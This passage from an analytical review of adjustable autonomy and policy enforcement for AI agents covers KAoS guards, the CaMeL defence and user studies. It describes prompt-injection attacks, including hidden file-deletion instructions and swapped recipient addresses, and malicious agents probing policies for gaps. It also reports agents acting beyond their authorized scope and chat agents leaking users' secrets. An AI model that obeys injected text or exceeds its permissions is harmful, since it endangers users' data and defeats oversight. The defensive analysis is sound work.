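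KAoS has two ways of preventing forbidden actions. The more powerful one, which blocks more of the routes to a forbidden action, works in the environment that runs the agent, such as the operating system or a virtual machine (a program that runs other programs and controls what they can reach). It applies to every program in that environment, whoever wrote it. One such virtual machine, Aroma, can also limit how much processor time, disk space and network capacity an agent uses, and how fast. This prevents harm that a check on individual actions would miss, such as the overload caused by an agent sending a million permitted messages in an hour.

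The other way is to extend the platform that agents use to find and contact each other. On one military platform, developers replaced a single reference in their code with a KAoS version, and from then on policies governed their agents. Agents without this change typically got very few permissions when dealing with agents that had it. This is a sensible incentive, but it means that KAoS sometimes depends on cooperation. Developers have to make the small change, and the other agents have to limit their dealings with agents that lack it.

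Where the check takes place also matters. Each KAoS policy specifies a site of enforcement, which is usually the resource that needs protection. If the administrators don't control the resource, they can put the check on the agent's side. For the frigate, Arabello could check either outgoing messages or requests to read the sensor records. The second is safer against a malicious agent, because an agent that has never read the frigate's position can't pass it off as a submarine's. But then Arabello-Intel couldn't use the records to warn Arabello's own navy that its frigate was near an enemy submarine.

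### Trust in the guard, and the time it takes

With an outside guard, people have to trust fewer programs and can examine them more carefully, but a mistake has larger consequences. When the rules are inside each agent, a fault in one agent affects that agent, whereas a fault in a guard can affect every agent it covers. Someone who gains control of the guard's policies can also permit anything. Kaa adds another component that has to be reliable.

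The designers also have to decide what happens if the enforcer stops working. If its failure blocks everything, an enemy could silence Arabello's agents by crashing one program. If its failure lets everything through, the same crash removes all the limits. Bradshaw and colleagues intend KAoS to keep enforcing policy even if any combination of its components fails or comes under attack, but they don't report a test of this.

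Speed seems a smaller problem. On an ordinary 2003 computer, resolving conflicts between policies took a fraction of a second, although adding a new policy to the reasoning program's database typically took about ten times as long. These delays occur when people change the rules, not each time an agent acts. Johnson and his colleagues later reported that checking an action took around ten milliseconds.

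If the guard takes ten milliseconds to check each action, nobody would notice the delay before an email is sent. But a robot that corrects its motors 200 times a second would need two seconds of checking for every second of movement. The guard could check only the robot's decision to enter a room, but then it couldn't enforce a rule about how the robot moves inside.

### Limits that a guard can't enforce alone

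A guard acts on requests, so it can block an action much more easily than it can force one. Suppose an agent must report its status to its supervisor every five minutes. If it doesn't, there is no request to intercept. For obligations like this, KAoS usually monitors the agent and checks afterwards whether it complied. If it didn't, the enforcer may try to fix the problem, reduce the agent's permissions or publish the failure so that others trust the agent less.

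KAoS can also use an "enabler", which performs the agent's duty for it. In this case, the enabler requests the agent's status every five minutes and sends the report to the supervisor. This works well for reporting, but an enabler couldn't perform a truck's duty to survey a bridge without a truck of its own.

Many of TRAC's rules are difficult for a different reason, which is that they concern the agent's choices and intentions. For example, a guard that observed only the vehicles' actions would have trouble with most of these rules, all from Myers and Morley:

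| TRAC rule | Could the guard enforce it alone? |
|---|---|
| Get permission before abandoning a survey with a priority above 3 | Partly. It can detect that the truck is leaving, but not whether the agent intends to come back. |
| Consult the supervisor when selecting a location for a staging base | No. It can block a base at an unapproved location, but it can't make the agent present the choice. |
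| Contact nongovernmental organizations before sending vehicles to the west coast | Mostly. It can hold the vehicles until somebody has made contact. |
| Keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations | Yes, if it keeps track of all the helicopters. |

A guard that rejects the agent's location for a staging base doesn't show the supervisor what the alternatives were. If it kept rejecting locations, the agent might eventually choose one she liked, but asking her where she wanted the base would be faster.

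The difficulty is greater when the choice doesn't affect the action. If a truck's exact and approximate route planners both produce the coast road, the truck takes that road whichever planner the agent uses. A guard that only observes the truck can't enforce a preference for the exact planner, but the agent's own metalevel plan could easily do so.

A guard would probably enforce the helicopter rule better than the agents would, because each agent controls only one helicopter. A guard that receives every takeoff request could count the helicopters still on the ground and refuse any request that would leave fewer than two.

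### Combining the two

The designs are compatible, and an agent that has both the rules and a guard can work better than one with only a guard. Suppose Friday's user has forbidden noon meetings, and only a guard enforces the ban. Friday plans to ask the user twice and, if he doesn't reply, move an eleven o'clock meeting to noon. It tries to do this at two minutes to eleven, but the guard blocks the move, and eight people are already on their way to a meeting that the organiser won't attend. If Friday had taken the ban into account from the start, it could have moved the meeting to two o'clock while people still had time to change their plans.

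The agent needs a way to learn the policies before it acts. Bradshaw and colleagues were adding queries to KAoS that would let users and other components check whether an action was permitted, find out their obligations and explore alternatives. An agent that could make these queries could make plans that avoid forbidden actions without its programmers having to build in a copy of every policy. Malicious agents could also use the answers to look for gaps in the policies.

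Consultation is also easier to enforce if the two designs work together. The agent presents the possible staging bases to the supervisor, and the guard blocks any base unless a record shows that she chose it. A faulty agent that forgets to consult her then can't build a base. But a malicious agent could still offer her three bad locations and leave out the good one.

Two checks are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the agent's own check misses one in 100 forbidden messages and the guard misses one in 50. If their failures are independent, one in 5,000 gets past both. But if the agent's misses all come from mislabelled ships and the guard relies on the same labels, the guard catches none of them, and one in 100 still gets through. It would be worth giving the frigate's guard its own source of information about ships, even one less accurate than the agent's.

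The guard is probably best used for a short list of bans on visible actions that could do serious harm. Other rules, such as how to choose between route planners, can stay inside the agent, where a mistake usually matters less and a guard wouldn't help much.

### Permissions outside the language model

Many current AI agents use a language model to decide what to do. A developer can put limits in the model's instructions, such as a rule against sending files to strangers. The model then has to apply the rule itself, as a TRAC agent does, but compliance is less certain. A TRAC agent checks its rules by a fixed procedure, while a language model may produce an action that violates its instructions. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted beyond their authorized scope, so the premise that agents may be faulty is hard to dispute for agents of this kind.

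These agents also combine two of the four cases above. They read emails and web pages written by strangers, which may contain instructions meant for the agent (prompt injection). A sound agent can start to behave like a malicious one after reading such instructions.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) puts the limits outside the model. Its system, CaMeL, uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code step by step. In one example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

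The first model gets only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. The second model reads the notes and extracts the two items, but it has no tools. The notes can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without reading them. An instruction hidden in the notes to delete all the user's files therefore has no effect.

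An attacker could still replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. The program would then follow the correct steps but send the document to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before it sends anything, it checks these records against a policy, for example that a document may go only to people who already have access to it. If the check fails, the interpreter can stop and ask the user.

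Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as office work and banking. It completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that handles confidential files, but perhaps not for one that only looks up train times.

CaMeL partly answers the objection that a guard can't observe an agent's choices. The first model has to write its plan as a program, so the interpreter can check how data moves between steps, which a guard that received only the final message couldn't do. But the interpreter can't check whether the plan is good or whether the notes are true. If an attacker changes the date of the next meeting in the notes and the user asks for a summary, CaMeL will include the wrong date without violating any policy.

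Somebody also has to write the policies. If they are too strict, a user who has had to approve 30 harmless emails in a row may well approve the next without checking the address.

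## Whether adjusting autonomy helps: experiments and the objection from interdependence

TRAC, Electric Elves and KAoS all rest on the claim that a person and an agent do better as a team if the agent's autonomy changes with the situation than if it stays fixed. The papers on the three systems report no controlled test of this claim.

A fair test has to compare an agent that adjusts its autonomy with the best fixed agent. Suppose that teams score 60, 70 and 90 points with agents fixed at low, medium and high autonomy, and 85 with an agent that switches between the three levels. The switching agent beats the average fixed agent, but the team would do better with an agent whose autonomy is always high.

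### A shared office

Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) ran such a comparison in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their agent, a robot in a computer game, followed handwritten rules instead of using a language model. The person and the robot sort deliveries on opposite sides of an office counter. Only the person can pick up documents, and only the robot can fetch the coloured labels that the documents need. Either can sort books or answer the doorbell when a new box arrives, but the person sees only what is in front of his character and may miss the bell. The team earns 5 points for every book or completed folder on the shelf and 1 point for each piece of rubbish in the bin.

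Fifty people took part, ten with each of five versions of the robot, and everyone played three trials of eight minutes. The versions differed in what the robot did when it ran out of work or noticed something more urgent:

| Version | What the robot does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries on, or stops if it can't | 206 |
| Low | Asks the person what to do | 197 |
| Moderate | Suggests a task and waits for approval | 203 |
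| High | Switches tasks and tells the person | 211 |
| Adaptive | Chooses between these responses to suit the situation | 220 |

For example, if the adaptive robot is confident about which colour label the person needs, it brings the label without asking. Otherwise, it asks him.

Salikutluk and colleagues write in their abstract that team performance "was best" with the adaptive robot. The average score was highest with that robot, but no difference in score between any two versions was statistically significant. The average was 9 points higher than with the high-autonomy robot, and scores within each version had a standard deviation of about 36. With that much variation, an experiment would need roughly 250 independent scores per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point difference. This experiment had 30 per version, from ten people, so it gives little evidence either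 way about whether teams perform best with the adaptive robot.

The one significant difference in performance was that teams accepted more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive robots than with the other three. This is a good reason to let a robot answer the door without asking, but not to change its autonomy during the game, since the high-autonomy robot always answers without asking. The extra deliveries may have added few points because a new box only replaces what the team has already sorted.

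The ratings are also mixed. On a five-point scale, participants rated the adaptive robot's intelligence at 3.6 on average and the other versions' at 2.6 or less, but Salikutluk and colleagues report a significant difference only between the adaptive robot and the one with no autonomy. For capability, the adaptive robot averaged 3.9, lower than the versions with low, moderate and high autonomy.

Salikutluk and colleagues think the game penalised mistakes too lightly to show large effects. When the robot brought a label of the wrong colour, people usually found a document to match it or ordered the right one, and lost only a little time. This is plausible, and a game with more serious mistakes might show clearer differences between the versions. But the experiment also favoured the adaptive robot, because its designers had based its rules partly on a pilot study of almost the same game, an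 advantage that a robot in a new workplace wouldn't have.

### Agents that speak for people in a group chat

In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that write messages on a person's behalf. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. Each of 450 people in the United States used an agent in a text chat with two programs, which played either colleagues in a weekly meeting or relatives discussing a family trip. Beforehand, participants supplied six real facts: three harmless ones that the agent might need and three that they wouldn't want the others to know. The agent received all six, only the harmless three, or none.

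Zhang and colleagues combined each of these with three levels of autonomy. One agent needed its user's approval for every message. Another sent everything itself while the user could only watch. The third, a selective agent, was the only one whose autonomy changed with the situation. It sent its messages itself unless a separate language model judged that a message might contain sensitive information, in which case it asked for approval.

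The study mainly measured privacy concern, trust and willingness to use the agent. It therefore tests how people felt about changing autonomy, and provides little evidence of how well the agent represented them.

When the agent knew all six facts, people who used the selective agent reported about 0.8 points less privacy concern on a seven-point scale than people who approved every message, and about 0.5 points more trust. Full autonomy didn't differ significantly from approving everything. Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that people would be most willing to use the selective agent. They count this hypothesis as supported, although they found no significant difference in willingness to use the three kinds of agent.

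The advantage disappeared when the agent had no secrets to reveal. If it knew only harmless facts, privacy concern was about the same with the selective agent as when every message needed approval. If it knew no personal facts, concern was about one point higher with the selective agent, according to the study's regression (−0.79 + 1.82 = 1.03). Perhaps a request to check for sensitive information worries people who had no reason to worry before.

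The results also include only those users of the selective agent for whom the detector worked at least once. Zhang and colleagues replaced 11 participants because the detector had missed their secrets and never given a correct warning, and another three because it had warned them about nothing, although real users would have had to deal with those mistakes.

Every agent that knew its user's secrets put at least one of them in a message. Of the 50 people who had to approve each message, 31 noticed sensitive information and 30 removed some of it. With the agent that asked selectively, 34 of 50 noticed sensitive information and 28 removed some. Asking selectively therefore seems to have protected people about as well as asking every time. But with either agent, around 40 percent of users apparently removed nothing, even though every version displayed warnings, so the right to approve messages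 doesn't protect users who overlook their own secrets.

Here is how the two experiments treated the seven questions from the KAoS comparison:

| Question | Office game | Group chat |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the change? | Varied: the person alone, or the person and the robot | Fixed: the software |
| Why? | Varied: only the adaptive robot considered its own confidence | Varied: for every message, for sensitive ones, or never |
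| What changes? | Fixed: who picks the robot's next task | Fixed: who decides whether to send a message |
| What holds by default? | Varied: the robot may or may not switch tasks without asking | Varied: the agent sends an ordinary message or holds it |
| How long does it last? | Varied: the whole session, or one situation | Fixed: one message |
| Who has the last word? | Fixed: the person | Varied: the user on all messages, on flagged ones, or on none |
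| Who enforces the limits? | Fixed: the robot's own program | Fixed: the chat software |

Both experiments varied several things at once, so a difference between two versions can't be attributed to any one change. Both also tested handovers rather than rule changes. The adaptive robot and the selective agent responded to each situation, but they followed fixed rules that no participant could edit.

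People who can change an agent's autonomy may not use the option much. Salikutluk and colleagues mention a 2014 field study by Alan and colleagues in which people could set the autonomy of an agent that helped them switch electricity tariffs. Half chose a semi-autonomous setting, the rest stayed at the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy.

### The objection from interdependence

These experiments test which party should make a decision. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Coactive Design* that this question leaves out much of what makes joint work succeed, because people and agents often work on the same thing at the same time. They propose that designers start from what the parties need from each other, an approach they call coactive design. The objection comes partly from KAoS researchers, since Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich worked on the system and Johnson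 led the paper on its robots that beep before they move.

Two parties are interdependent when what one does depends on what the other does, usually in both directions. A dependency is hard if the work can't proceed until it is met. In the office game, the person can't file a document until the robot brings a label. A dependency is soft if the work could proceed without help but would go better with it. If the robot announces that it is going to the door, the person can stay where he is. Without the announcement, both might walk to the door, but the team would still get its delivery.

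Coactive design asks for three properties that help people and agents to manage these dependencies. They closely resemble the KAoS group's earlier requirements for coordination:

- Observability means that each party can find out what it needs to know about the other's state, and about what the other knows of the task.
- Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

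An agent can lose some of these properties as it gains autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, consider a computer that lists the options when a person asks, and picks one when he asks it to. Suppose the designers let it go straight from listing to picking. The computer now has more autonomy, but the person no longer controls when it picks. He also doesn't see the options it rejected, so he can't point out one he knows is better.

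*Coactive Design* calls TRAC's approach, and adjustable autonomy in general, "autonomy-centered" because they focus on who gets a task and who controls it. *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams* similarly notes that adaptive automation often gives a whole task to either the person or the robot.

Part of this criticism is unfair to the three systems. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* claims that adjustable autonomy relies on levels, but none of the three uses a single scale.

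The rest of the criticism is more serious. A system could be designed with sensible answers to all seven questions and still leave each party ignorant of what the other is doing. Some complaints from the office game fit this criticism. One participant wanted the robot to announce which label it was about to bring, so that he could choose his next document. Another complained that the robot asked him to answer the door when he was already on his way past it and would have answered it anyway. The first complaint is about predicting the robot, and the second is about the robot's failure to predict the person. Raising or lowering the robot's autonomy wouldn't obviously have solved either problem.

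Johnson and colleagues also observed 12 people, in teams of two to eight with no agents, as they searched rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. Typically, about 60 percent of their messages concerned where the blocks were or how a job was going. The teams could have finished without these messages. Their frequency suggests they are useful but doesn't prove it, since talking took the players almost no effort.

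### An experiment on raising autonomy in a joint task

For *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) turned the block game into an experiment with 24 students at Delft University of Technology. Each student worked with a software agent. The two partners couldn't see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. Every student played once with each of four versions of the agent:

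1. The student directs every step, such as going to a room, entering it and picking up a block.
2. The agent combines steps, so that one command takes it to a room and through the door.
3. The student tells the agent which colour to find or deliver, and it chooses which rooms to search.
4. The agent does the whole job after a single command.

The agent made no mistakes in its tasks, but it reported to the student only when it had finished one. Johnson and colleagues expected each increase in autonomy to reduce the student's work but also make the agent more opaque, meaning harder to follow and anticipate. They predicted that the opacity would at some point outweigh the saved work, so the most autonomous agent wouldn't be the best teammate.

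The students' rankings clearly confirmed the first two predictions. As autonomy rose, the students found the agent less demanding and were less aware of what it was doing or would do next.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average completion times were worse at the highest level of autonomy, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.20). If autonomy made no difference, differences this large would still turn up in about one experiment in five. Completion times varied by around 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical error wasted perhaps 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues add that 83 percent of students (20) weren't fastest with the most autonomous agent, but we would expect 75 percent (18) if all four versions were equally good. *RT4T*, a later paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, nevertheless lists time among the measures on which performance peaked and then declined.

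The errors are better evidence of poor coordination. With the most autonomous agent, the two partners sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one. This agent also kept the student from entering a room far more often than the other versions did. Teams lost five of their ten missing blocks in these games, though ten is too few to prove much. Of the students, 63 percent said the team with the third version had performed best, and only 17 percent chose the fourth.

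These results show that an agent can cause new problems if it makes more decisions without telling its partner about them. They don't show that telling him would solve the problems, because no version of the agent told him. A fifth version could have done the whole job while announcing, for example, that it was going to fetch the red block. If it had kept the low workload of the fourth version and avoided the duplicated work, the result would have directly supported coactive design.

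The experiment also doesn't test adjustable autonomy, because the agent's level of autonomy was fixed throughout each game. It varied how much the agent decided, which addresses the question of what changes but not the other six questions. A supporter of adjustable autonomy could even use the result to argue that the agent should choose colours itself while its partner is busy and wait for instructions when the partner is free.

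### Why handovers are still necessary

Many decisions have a single outcome, however many parties contribute to them. If Friday's user is late for a meeting, he and Friday can work out together what to do about it. He might send a message that he will be there in ten minutes, and Friday would not need to ask. Sharing information like this could make many handovers unnecessary. But if he doesn't know when he will arrive, or doesn't reply, the meeting must still be either rescheduled or left as it is, and Friday needs a way to determine whether it may make that choice.

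The same goes for the object that might be a mine. The robot and the supervisor can examine it together, but somebody has to declare the lane safe or unsafe. If the supervisor disagrees with the robot's classifier, better communication will help explain why, but it won't settle who makes the final decision.

Johnson and colleagues don't deny any of this. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* calls for systems that support "task handoffs" as well as joint participation in shared tasks. In *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots*, Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues require robots to take direction from authorized people at any time, by remote control, detailed instructions or general guidance, and to switch easily between these modes. So their objection is that handovers alone aren't enough.

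Handovers also work better when the parties already know the relevant facts about each other. Suppose a truck's agent asks its supervisor for permission to abandon a survey. If it has been reporting its progress, she knows that only one bridge is left and can answer at once. Without those reports, she has to ask or guess while injured people wait. But progress reports alone wouldn't settle whether the agent may leave.

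KAoS can already require some of this communication, such as a beep before a robot moves or a notice that it has failed. But users must still work out which messages a partner needs, and sending every message doesn't solve the problem. In the office game, the low-autonomy robot sent an average of 73 messages per trial, or one every seven seconds, and people responded to 27 percent of them.

A useful experiment would test the two ideas together by running the block game with four versions of the agent, with fixed or changing autonomy and with or without announcements of what it is about to do. If changing the agent's autonomy helped only when it also made announcements, designers should work on communication first. If it helped equally in both cases, they could add either improvement first.
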